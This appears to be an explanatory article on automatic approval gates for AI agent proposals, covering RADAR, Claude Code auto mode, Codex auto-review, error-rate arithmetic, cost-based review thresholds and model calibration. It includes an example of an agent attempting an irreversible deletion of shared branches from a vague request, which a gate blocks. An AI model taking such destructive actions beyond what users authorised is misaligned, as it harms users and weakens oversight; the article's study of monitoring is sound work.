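# Automatic approval of AI-generated proposals: risk, cost and benefit scores, confidence thresholds, and the errors that get through

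## What an approval gate does and the errors it can make

AI systems now write code changes, issue commands on working computers and draft decisions on individual cases. An approval gate is a procedure that approves, blocks or escalates such proposals before they take effect. A proposal is anything an AI system puts forward for approval, and the proposer may be the AI system itself or a person using one. Escalating a proposal means sending it to a person for a decision. Approval is automatic if no person reviews the proposal before it takes effect.

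Most recent evidence on approval gates comes from software engineering, where engineers can often undo a bad change within minutes. Findings from that setting may not apply to a refused loan or a stopped benefit payment. Automatic approval is also used outside programming. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS (2025), lets customers set criteria and have its matching cost-saving recommendations applied daily, weekly or monthly. Customers can reverse an action afterwards from the same dashboard.

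### One code change and one command

Suppose an AI tool at Meta deletes unused code from forty files. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, the gate that would check this change. RADAR checks where the change came from and whether that source qualifies for automation. A machine-learning model then ranks the change by how likely it is to cause a production incident, meaning a fault in the live service, and a language model reads the code. Fixed checks run last. If the change passes everything, it joins the shared codebase without a human reading it. If the language model finds a bug or an exposed password, RADAR escalates the change, which means a human reviewer must look at it. A block would send the change back to the tool that wrote it. Meta's tool already does something close to this on its own, trying again when a build or a test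 fails.

The command comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the approval gate in a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". In the version-control system Git, a branch is a separate line of work on a codebase, stored on the developer's own machine or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode blocks such a command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

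After that block, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and can look for a safer route, perhaps deleting only the local branches. The system stops and escalates to the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a similar gate in the coding agent Codex, where a denied agent must either find a materially safer path or stop and ask. Users can also set some outcomes in advance. Anthropic provides allow, ask and deny rules for Claude Code, and deny rules take effect before ask rules.

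The same command would have been fine if the user had named those branches on the server and asked for them to be deleted. The safety of the code change depends mostly on what the code does, but to assess the command, a gate also needs the authorisation scope, which is the set of actions and targets that the user or organisation has permitted.

### Risk, confidence and benefit

Many gates reduce a proposal to one or more numbers before deciding whether to approve it. A risk score ranks proposals by how likely they are to cause harm, or by how much harm they could cause. Meta's risk score is a percentile, so a setting of P50 admits the 50% of changes with the lowest risk, and P5 admits only the lowest 5%. A percentile doesn't give the actual incident rate, so the safest half could cause one incident per thousand changes or one per million.

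A confidence score is a model's rating of how likely its judgment is to be right. RADAR requires the language model that reads the code to rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher and to sort every part of the change into a safe category. A score of 8 means "right eight times in ten" only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Someone has to check the calibration by comparing scores with outcomes.

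A change can be rated high-risk even when a model is confident about it. Adams and colleagues describe a large but trivial refactor, a rewrite that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Simple checks on file paths and metadata may flag it as risky, while a model that reads the code can be confident that it is harmless. A one-line change to how a payment service rounds amounts would deserve a high risk score even if a model were almost certain that it worked as described, because any mistake would reach every customer.

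The benefit score estimates what the organisation would gain if the proposal went ahead. AWS Compute Optimizer, which recommends better-suited servers, reports benefit separately from the downside. Each recommendation includes an estimated saving, a performance risk (the likelihood that the new server will run short of capacity) and a migration effort rated from very low to high. Moving to servers with AWS's own Graviton processors can improve price-performance by up to 40%, but the effort is rated high when the customer's software has no known version for that type of chip. A recommendation can therefore combine a large saving and a low performance risk with a lot of work. The estimated saving also needs checking, because a customer who already has discounts may save much less than list prices suggest.

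*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes that an organisation weigh four separate quantities when deciding how much autonomy to give an agent: expected value, money spent, expected loss from failure, and human attention. The organisation sets the weights as a matter of policy. This seems right, because a single blended score would let a large enough saving cancel out a serious risk without anyone having decided that it should.

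Whether the user has permitted an action is separate from all these estimates. OpenAI (2026) allows its gate to approve low-risk actions, and also high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic also treated permission separately when it re-graded a set of coding sessions, using one scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of harm and another for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database rates a 7 for severity whoever requested it, but whether the deletion was a mistake depends on how explicitly the user asked for it.

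### Four rates from one table

To count a gate's errors, someone has to label proposals as good or bad. Take "bad" to mean that a well-informed reviewer with enough time would have refused the proposal. The gate's threshold is the score at which it changes its decision, and wherever the threshold lies, four rates describe the result:

- The miss rate is the share of bad proposals that the gate approves.
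- The false-block rate is the share of good proposals that the gate blocks or escalates.
- The approved-error rate is the share of automatically approved proposals that are bad.
- Coverage is the share of all proposals that the gate approves automatically.

The names for these error rates vary. Anthropic calls the miss rate the "false-negative rate" and the false-block rate the "false positive rate." OpenAI's researchers report recall, the share of bad proposals that the gate catches, which is 100% minus the miss rate.

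Suppose a gate has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5%, and escalates everything it does not approve. If it receives 10,000 proposals and 1% are bad, it approves 10 of the 100 bad proposals. It also approves 9,405 of the 9,900 good ones and escalates the other 495. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for the same gate when 5% of proposals are bad.

| Out of 10,000 proposals | 1% bad | 5% bad |
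|---|---:|---:|
| Bad proposals | 100 | 500 |
| Bad, approved | 10 | 50 |
| Bad, escalated | 90 | 450 |
| Good proposals | 9,900 | 9,500 |
| Good, approved | 9,405 | 9,025 |
| Good, escalated | 495 | 475 |
| All approved | 9,415 | 9,075 |
| All escalated | 585 | 925 |
| Coverage | 94.15% | 90.75% |
| Approved-error rate | 0.11% | 0.55% |

The same ten wrongly approved proposals give a miss rate of 10%, which sounds poor, and an approved-error rate of 0.11%, which sounds excellent. The first is a share of the 100 bad proposals, and the second is a share of the 9,415 approvals. Approving everything unseen would have given an approved-error rate of only 1%, because few proposals were bad to begin with, and the gate cuts that rate by a factor of about nine.

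In the right-hand column the approved-error rate is five times as high, though nobody has touched the gate. If $p$ is the share of proposals that are bad, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-block rate, then

$$\text{approved-error rate} = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The denominator is the coverage, which barely changes while $p$ is small, so the approved-error rate rises almost in proportion to $p$. With 5% of proposals bad, the miss rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.9% to bring the approved-error rate back to 0.11%. The people who review the proposals the gate doesn't approve would also notice the change, since their queue grows from 585 proposals to 925 and the share that is bad rises from roughly 15% to nearly half.

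The bad share can rise because a team gives its agent harder tasks or switches to a weaker model. The arithmetic uses the same miss rate for the extra bad proposals as for the old ones. If the extra ones are harder to catch, the miss rate rises too, and the approved-error rate rises by more than the table shows.

In practice, some of the cells are hard to fill. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent may act without asking. A separate AI model reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In total, 9,993 actions went ahead, so coverage was 99.93%.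 The miss rate can't be calculated because the counts don't show how many of those actions were bad.

Anthropic measured the miss rate on 52 real dangerous actions that its staff had collected and the false-block rate on 10,000 ordinary actions. Calculating an approved-error rate from these figures also requires the share of bad actions in everyday traffic. An organisation can instead estimate the approved-error rate directly from an audit sample, a random selection of automatically approved proposals that people review later. The sample needs to be large because, at an approved-error rate of 0.11%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one bad proposal on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none.

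### Why organisations are automating approval now

The best long-run record of what happens when the number of proposals grows comes from a single mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. (A pull request is a code change submitted for inclusion in the shared codebase.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

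Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to developers' own adoption and use of AI. They could not tell how much of the remaining increase, which occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, came from AI.

Human review did not keep up with the company's pull requests, which reached 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews included no written comments, and the share of all pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Among changes that did get a commented review, the slowest tenth still took longer in 2026 than before the surge. The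 company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review, and late in the period it began to approve some automatically.

Over the same months, the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, did not rise. Bug fixes soon after AI-authored changes showed no clear increase either. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the evidence is limited. A revert records an error that somebody noticed and chose to undo. The share of reverts therefore resembles the approved-error rate but leaves out unnoticed errors, which matter most when fewer people are checking. It also misses incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out such problems. The firm had no limits on its AI budget and many new repositories, so it may have had an easier time than most.

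Data from other organisations show a similar but less steep trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use throughout the period, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds. By June 2026 they had reached 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others. At Meta, code changes per developer rose 51% in a year. Human approval doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see.

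Companies should decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, according to He and colleagues. There are five competing views on which proposals should qualify. The first is to skip review whenever the reviewer's time costs more than the harm the review would prevent on average. The second is to set the threshold by testing the gate on labelled cases, and to allow automatic approval only if the test supports, with a stated level of certainty, an error rate below a limit fixed beforehand. RADAR's approach is to open automatic approval to one low-risk class of change at a time and run several different kinds of check on each change. OpenAI and Anthropic have a second AI model judge whether an agent's action is safe enough and within what the user permitted. Others hold that consequential decisions should be made by a person with the authority, information and time to refuse,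 however well the proposal scores.

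## Reviewing only where review is worth its cost

When an organisation sends every proposal to a reviewer, its reviewers spend time on typo corrections that they could have spent on changes to the payment system. One view is that a proposal should be reviewed only if the harm that review prevents, on average, outweighs the time it takes, the delay it causes and the good proposals it turns away. On this view, the organisation should approve the rest without review and accept that some approvals will turn out badly. People who hold this view point out that human reviewers also miss errors, and that a company with a fixed number of reviewers is already choosing which errors to let through.

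### From smudged characters to approvals

Engineers designing machines that read print were the first to calculate when human review is worth its cost. Such a machine can guess at a smudged letter or pass it to a clerk. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, gave each outcome a weight in advance and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected cost, which is the probability-weighted average. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when the machine should pass a letter on instead of guessing. Engineers now call this Chow's rule, and they call the choice not to guess the reject option.

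*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for cases with two possible answers. Suppose an error costs 1 and handing the case to a reviewer costs 0.2. The machine should answer only if it is more than 80% sure, because at 80% the expected cost of answering is 0.2, the same as the cost of review.

Errors usually differ in how much harm they do, though. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) uses the example of a bank deciding whether to approve credit card purchases. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a legitimate purchase earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On those figures, the bank should approve a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is below 15.5%, but a $10,000 purchase only if the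 chance is below 2.1%, so it can be right to refuse a large purchase that is almost certainly legitimate.

Later work added deferral as a middle option between accepting and rejecting. *CATWAY* (2026), which concerns decisions by robots, builds on Yao's three-way decision model, which assigns a loss to accepting, deferring and rejecting in each possible state of the world. *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) applies the model to loans. With the handbook's invented losses, the bank refuses applicants whose chance of being a good risk is 28.6% or less, approves those at 94.7% or more, and sends the rest to manual review.

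### The rule for three choices

A clerk reading a smudged letter is nearly always right and nobody minds the wait. Reviewers of code changes miss faults, turn away good work and keep people waiting, so the rule for an approval gate needs more terms:

- $p$ is the chance that the proposal is bad.
- $L$ is the loss if a bad proposal goes ahead.
- $B$ is the benefit if a good proposal goes ahead.
- $c$ is the cost of the review, mostly the reviewer's time.
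- $d$ is the cost of delay while the proposal waits.
- $r$ is the share of bad proposals that reviewers catch.
- $w$ is the share of good proposals that reviewers wrongly reject.

A blocked proposal changes nothing, so it counts as zero. The other outcomes follow from the definitions.

| Choice | Value if the proposal is good | Value if it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Approve automatically | $B$ | $-L$ |
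| Send to a reviewer | $(1-w)B - c - d$ | $-(1-r)L - c - d$ |
| Block | $0$ | $0$ |

Weighting each column by its probability gives $(1-p)B - pL$ for automatic approval and $(1-p)(1-w)B - p(1-r)L - c - d$ for review. Automatic approval is at least as good as review when

$$prL \le c + d + (1-p)wB.$$

The left side is the loss that a review would prevent. The right side is the price of preventing it: the reviewer's time, the delay, and the benefit lost when reviewers turn away good work. Solving for $p$ gives the threshold for approving without review:

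$$p \le \frac{c + d + wB}{rL + wB}.$$

Review, in turn, is at least as good as blocking when

$$p \le \frac{(1-w)B - c - d}{(1-r)L + (1-w)B}.$$

Elkan warns about an easy mistake in filling in such a table. A widely used German credit dataset came with a cost of 0 for refusing a customer who would have defaulted and 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid. The bank lends nothing in either case, so its cash is the same. Whoever wrote the table counted a missed profit as a cost in one cell but measured the other cells from a different baseline. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the position before the decision. In the table above, a blocked good proposal is therefore worth zero, not minus $B$, because the benefit is already counted under approval.

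### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a code change is worth $200 if it is good and loses $10,000 if it is bad. A review costs $30, and the delay costs another $10. Reviewers catch half of the bad changes and wrongly reject 2% of the good ones.

The gate should then approve a change automatically if the chance that it is bad is below 0.88%, send it to a reviewer if the chance is between 0.88% and 3.0%, and block it if the chance is above 3.0%.

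| Chance that the change is bad | Approve automatically | Send to a reviewer | Block |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | **$149** | $130 | $0 |
| 2% | −$4 | **$52** | $0 |
| 5% | −$310 | −$104 | **$0** |

A simpler rule is in common use. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), an answer goes to review when the probability of a fault exceeds the review cost divided by the loss it would prevent. With a $30 review and a $10,000 loss, the threshold would be 0.3%, and many more changes would go to reviewers. This rule has no term for faults that reviewers miss, good work they reject, or time spent waiting.

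The catch rate matters most. At 13.6%, a figure from research on human reviewers, review is never the best choice for any change in this example. A change with a 2% chance of being bad would lose $21 on average if it went to a reviewer, compared with $4 if the gate approved it unread. The gate is left with two options, and the line between approving and blocking lies at 1.96%. In general, some proposals are worth reviewing only if

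$$r - w > (c+d)\left(\frac{1}{B} + \frac{1}{L}\right),$$

which works out here at a catch rate above 22.4%. A company whose reviewers do worse than that gains nothing by sending them more changes like these. It would do better to improve the reviews or to make bad changes less costly.

Bhati notes that besides catching faults, code review spreads knowledge, keeps designs consistent and establishes who is responsible for what. The rule can account for these benefits by subtracting their value from the cost of a review. If each review taught somebody something worth $20, the threshold for automatic approval would drop from 0.88% to 0.48%.

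### What the rule saved in one trial

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested this kind of rule on a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for migrating salmon. They set the cost of an expert review at 1, a false alarm at 3 and a missed warm day at 100, then scored each policy on 1,208 days that the model had not seen. Reviewing every prediction costs 1 per day. Accepting every prediction without review cost about 2.6 per day, mostly because of missed warm days. Chow's rule sent 31% of days to a reviewer and cost 0.416 per day.

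But moving the model's own cutoff to reflect the unequal costs, without any review, achieved most of that improvement, bringing the cost down to 0.596. Review lowered it further to 0.416, but that figure is optimistic because the simulated reviewers were never wrong. When Yu and colleagues set the cost of a missed day at only 5 times the cost of a review, their rule for choosing which days to review did slightly worse than full automation (0.275 against 0.268 per day).

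They also derived how accurate a reviewer needs to be. Review makes the decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the model *on the cases sent to review*, which in this trial meant more than 93% of the time. Those are the hard cases, so a reviewer's accuracy in everyday work is weak evidence of whether they would exceed 93% on them.

### What a large benefit changes

Under the rule, a high benefit score is only a weak reason to approve a proposal without review. If the change in the worked example were worth $2,000 instead of $200, the threshold for automatic approval would rise only from 0.88% to 1.59%. The benefit affects the comparison only through the 2% of good changes that reviewers wrongly reject, because a good change that passes review still delivers its benefit.

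The upper line moves much further, from 3.0% to 27.6%. The gate should send a valuable change to a reviewer even when it has a one-in-four chance of being bad, but discard a low-value change with the same risk. On these figures, a change worth less than about $84 never justifies a review, so the gate should approve or discard it.

So the estimated benefit matters mostly for deciding whether a doubtful proposal is worth reviewing, and only slightly for deciding whether a proposal can skip review. The estimate should also cover everyone affected. When a bank turns away a sound borrower, it loses a small profit, but the borrower may lose a house, so a threshold based only on the bank's gains and losses will be wrong.

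### Making a bad approval cheaper

The loss is partly a matter of engineering. Suppose the company first releases each change to 5% of its customers and watches for faults (software engineers call this a canary release). If the watch catches 80% of bad changes while they have done 5% of the damage, the average loss falls from $10,000 to $2,400:

$$0.8 \times 500 + 0.2 \times 10{,}000 = 2{,}400.$$

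The threshold for automatic approval rises from 0.88% to 3.7%. Some changes that used to need a reviewer are now approved without one, and the company is better off even though more bad changes reach the first customers. This assumes reviewers would catch half of what the canary release misses. If both tend to catch the same obvious faults, reviewers add less than that, and the threshold rises further.

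Being able to undo a change also reduces the loss from wrongly approving it, as long as the harm stops when the change is undone. Deleting the wrong branch of code does little harm if the gate archives the branch first. But a company can't take back an email to a customer or a published password. Bhati counts reversibility and the number of systems affected as part of an agent's risk budget. Both belong in the loss, since they have little to do with how likely the change is to be wrong.

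Rare disasters are harder to handle because they can raise the average loss from a bad change well above $10,000. If one bad change in a thousand costs $50 million and the rest cost $10,000, the average loss is about $60,000 and the line for automatic approval falls to 0.15%. If the disaster happens once in ten thousand bad changes, the average is $15,000 and the line is at 0.59%. A company that has seen 500 bad changes and no disaster can't tell which rate applies, because at one in a thousand it would still have a 61% chance of seeing none. It is probably better to cap the damage, for instance with spending limits or by keeping agents away from the backups, and to exclude from the calculation any action whose worst outcome nobody can cap.

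The rule also evaluates each proposal in isolation. But agents build on their own earlier work, so an unnoticed mistake can spoil later actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the expected harm of an unreviewed action rise with the share of actions left unreviewed. When that harm is about a third of the cost of a review, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78%. When it is four-fifths of the cost, the best share is only 8%. If errors didn't spread, the best share would be 100% in both cases. These percentages are illustrations, because the model assumes that all actions are equally risky and that reviews catch every error. Still, a gate that sets its threshold one proposal at a time will approve too much if errors spread.

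### When review hours are fixed

So far we have assumed that a review costs $30 whether the company needs ten a day or a thousand. Most companies can't hire reviewers by the hour, so they have to choose which proposals to review in the hours they have. Chow's 1957 paper included a version of this problem, which was to minimize errors for a given share of rejected characters.

Yu and colleagues prove that when the number of reviews is limited, the best policy is to review cases in order of expected saving, largest first, and stop early if the saving reaches zero. Each review then saves less than the one before. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) reaches a similar policy by choosing a lower and an upper threshold together so that the number of cases between them fits the review budget.

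For an approval gate, the saving from reviewing a change is the value of review minus the value of approving or blocking the change without review, whichever is higher. In the worked example, review saves $6 on a change with a 1% chance of being bad, $52 at 2%, and $5 at 2.9%. Review is most valuable when approving and blocking have about equal value. The riskiest changes don't belong at the top of the queue, because the gate can block them without review. If some reviews take five minutes and others two hours, they should be ranked by saving per hour.

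Queues make the sums worse. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts while new ones keep arriving at random. Average waiting time is proportional to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the team's capacity in use. At 80% the fraction equals 4, and at 95% it equals 19. If the $10 delay cost in the example belongs to a team at 80% of capacity, the same wait costs about $47 at 95%. The band of changes worth reviewing shrinks from 0.88–3.0% to about 1.6–2.3%, and it vanishes altogether once the delay costs more than $64.

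Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that overloaded reviewers act rationally when they check less, and that scrutiny falls when it would matter most. This result follows from the expected-cost view, but it is also a warning about it. Lowering the gate's standards whenever the queue grows may be correct for that afternoon, but the company may be short of reviewers all year. The company can use the ranking to check. If reviewing the changes left over each evening would have saved $50 apiece after paying for the review, it should hire more reviewers.

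### Why risk grids and weighted scores mislead

Many organisations rate likelihood and severity as low, medium or high instead of calculating risk numerically. They then read the priority off a coloured grid, where green proposals can go ahead and red ones can't. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), a mathematical analysis of these grids, found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

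Colouring the grid more carefully doesn't fix this. Cox set out three modest conditions, including that everything in a red cell should be riskier than everything in a green one. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets all three. In that colouring, the low-likelihood row and the low-severity column are green, the cell where both are high is red, and the rest are yellow.

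Even that grid ranks some proposals in the wrong order. If likelihood (0 to 100%) and loss ($0 to $10,000) are each divided into equal thirds, a proposal with a 35% chance of losing $3,500 is yellow because it is medium on both scales. Its expected loss is $1,225. A proposal with a 32% chance of losing $10,000 has an expected loss of $3,200, but it is green because its likelihood is just inside the low band.

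Such grids are especially bad for approval gates. Every decision in the worked example depends on probabilities between zero and about 3%, and a grid that divides probability into thirds would label them all "low". Narrower bands at the bottom of the scale would help, but each band would still mix proposals on both sides of a threshold. Cox also found that grids can do worse than picking at random when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Software changes probably fit that pattern, because engineers take the most care over the changes that could do the most damage.

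Weighted scores fail in a different way, because high marks on some criteria can offset a very low mark on another. Suppose a gate marks proposals out of ten for value, low cost, ease of undoing and safety, and approves any proposal that averages at least 7. A proposal with marks of 9, 9, 10 and 0 passes, despite scoring 0 for safety. The gate should multiply rather than add, because severity matters in proportion to likelihood, and a low cost doesn't make a disaster less likely.

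Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues against such averages for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A system can copy almost every character correctly and still lose the brackets that mark a payroll payment of 480,000 as money going out. Lonkar therefore sets a separate limit on errors in amounts, signs and identifiers, and a high overall score cannot make up for exceeding it. Bhati's measure of finished work similarly multiplies pass marks of 1 and fail marks of 0, so a single failed check makes the score zero.

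This criticism also applies to expected cost, since a large enough benefit will outweigh any finite loss. But expected cost expresses the trade-off in money, at a rate that someone wrote down and others can dispute. Some requirements, such as having permission, shouldn't be traded off at all, however low the risk of harm, so they have to be checked before the calculation.

### A test of thresholds that vary with severity

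If the right threshold depends on the loss, a gate should require more confidence before allowing dangerous actions than harmless ones. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) had a model read the description of an office task and decide which of 15 permissions to give the agent, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan sorted the permissions into three risk tiers and compared a single confidence cutoff with cutoffs that rose with the tier.

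The risk measure adds 3, 2 or 1 points for each unnecessary permission, depending on its tier, and averages the total over all tasks. A task counts as handled if the agent received every permission it needed. Noyan tested RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for this job, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that worked from six examples.

| Confidence needed for high-, medium- and low-risk permissions | RoBERTa: risk points per task | RoBERTa: tasks handled | Haiku: risk points per task | Haiku: tasks handled |
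|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.65 | 78% | 1.12 | 89% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.53 | 79% | 0.91 | 86% |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.42 | 73% | 0.67 | 78% |

With RoBERTa, the tiered cutoffs left less risk and stopped fewer tasks than a flat cutoff of 0.5. Over 100 tasks, a flat 0.8 removed 11 more risk points than the tiered cutoffs but stopped six more tasks, so the tiered cutoffs are better if stopping a task is worse than leaving about 1.8 risk points. With Haiku, the tiered cutoffs left less risk than a flat 0.5 but stopped more tasks.

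These results modestly support varying the threshold. The test had only 100 invented tasks, so 78% and 79% differ by one task, and none of the tasks was an attack. The weights of 3, 2 and 1 are also far too close together if one permission exposes a customer database and another exposes a calendar. Before the experiments, Noyan set two requirements for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be missing a permission they needed, and precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten granted permissions were needed. No setting met both. The tiered RoBERTa setting reached the required precision but left 21% of tasks without a permission they needed.

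### What if the probabilities and losses are guesses?

The chance that a particular change is bad and the cost if it is are both guesses, so a threshold of 0.88% looks falsely precise. The usual response is to vary the guesses and see how the results change.

| Change to the worked example | Approve below | Block above |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.88% | 3.0% |
| Loss of $1,000 | 8.7% | 22% |
| Loss of $5,000 | 1.8% | 5.8% |
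| Loss of $20,000 | 0.44% | 1.5% |
| Loss of $100,000 | 0.09% | 0.31% |
| Reviewers catch 30% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Reviewers catch 80% | 0.55% | 7.1% |
| Reviewers wrongly reject 10% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Review costs $60 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The thresholds shift a lot with the guesses behind them, especially the guess about the loss, but many individual decisions stay the same. On the original figures, a change can skip review if its probability of being bad multiplied by its loss is less than about $88. Correcting a help page might have a 0.1% chance of going wrong and a loss of $100, which gives an expected loss of ten cents. The gate should still approve it even if both guesses were 25 times too low. A change to how a payment service rounds amounts, with a 0.5% chance of a $200,000 loss, has an expected loss of $1,000 and would still need review if that figure were ten times too high.

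Guesses matter for the changes in between, where mistakes tend to cost little. If the gate approves a change with an estimated 0.7% chance of causing a loss and the true chance is 1.4%, the company gives up $26 on average by not reviewing it. Reviewing everything still involves a guess, namely that every proposal, including changes to help pages, carries an expected loss of more than $88.

The probabilities are harder to defend when a language model supplies them. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers to estimate the chance that a patch would fail its tests. They then raised the stated cost of approving a bad patch from one to ten times that of rejecting a good one, and lowered the approval threshold printed in the instructions to match. The patches were the same, so the probabilities should not have changed, but they moved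 by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. The experiment can't separate the effect of the new cost from that of the threshold, though one model, Mistral, often gave the printed threshold as its estimate.

Much of that movement was ordinary variation between runs, and subtracting it left 2 to 7 points, which is still large for a gate with a threshold of 0.88%. When Kudum and colleagues let the models choose whether to approve under the tenfold cost, all four did worse than a gate that rejected every patch. As a remedy, they asked the models for the risk without mentioning costs and applied the costs afterwards in ordinary code. That removed the excess losses, but at a tenfold cost the gate approved nothing, because the estimates didn't separate good patches from bad ones well enough. Half the patches in the test were deliberately bad, so a gate could approve more where most changes are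 good.

Keeping risk and cost separate also lets a company change the losses it assigns without retraining the model that estimates risk, an advantage *CATWAY* also stresses. Where possible, the risk estimate should come from outcomes, such as how often similar changes had to be undone. This can take a lot of data. Yu and colleagues used a 1% threshold for missed warm days and trained a risk model on 1,195 past cases. It ranked errors slightly better than the original model's confidence did, but it cost more per day than applying Chow's rule to that confidence.

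Past outcomes are also a poor guide to a proposal unlike any before it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the training data contains similar cases with different outcomes, from novelty, where it contains no similar cases. A low risk score is informative only for cases similar to those in the data. Yu and colleagues added a check that raised the estimated risk to at least 50% for unfamiliar conditions, then moved the system to ten other river stations. The check sent every day to review, so nothing was approved automatically. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, assuming reviewers who never made mistakes and had unlimited time.

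## Setting the threshold by a statistical bound on errors

The cost rule requires the probability that each proposal is bad, which language models often estimate poorly. Under the statistical approach, an organisation instead tests the gate on labelled proposals and looks for a threshold at which the results show, with 95% confidence for example, that the approved-error rate is at most 1%. If no threshold passes, a person reviews every proposal.

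An inaccurate probability from the confidence score then doesn't make the limit wrong, because the score only sets the order in which the gate approves proposals. The count of bad proposals among those approved comes from the labels.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If a gate prompts a model to judge whether a code change is safe and accepts only "yes" or "no", the probability of the answer can serve as the confidence score. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes two other methods, which also work when a vendor doesn't reveal token probabilities. The gate can prompt the model to state its confidence as a number, as RADAR does. Or it can repeat the same question and count how often the answers agree, so nine "yes" answers out of ten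 give a score of 90%. Agreement doesn't guarantee a right answer, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

Researchers also combine these methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model state its confidence as a decimal, but uses the probabilities of all ten digits that could follow the decimal point instead of only the digit the model writes. Each digit counts as the middle of its range (0.95 for 9), and the confidence is the average of these values weighted by probability. A model that gives 60% to 9 and 40% to 7 therefore gets a confidence of 0.87.

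To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. If a model is about 90% confident in 100 answers and 80 of them are right, that bin is off by 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over all the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

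where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better.

General-purpose language models tend to do badly on these measures. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a baseline that answers at random with calibrated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, calibration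 can get worse after reinforcement learning.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open-weight models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while average error ranged from 3% on the easiest dataset to 80% on the hardest. The models were most overconfident on the datasets with the highest error rates.

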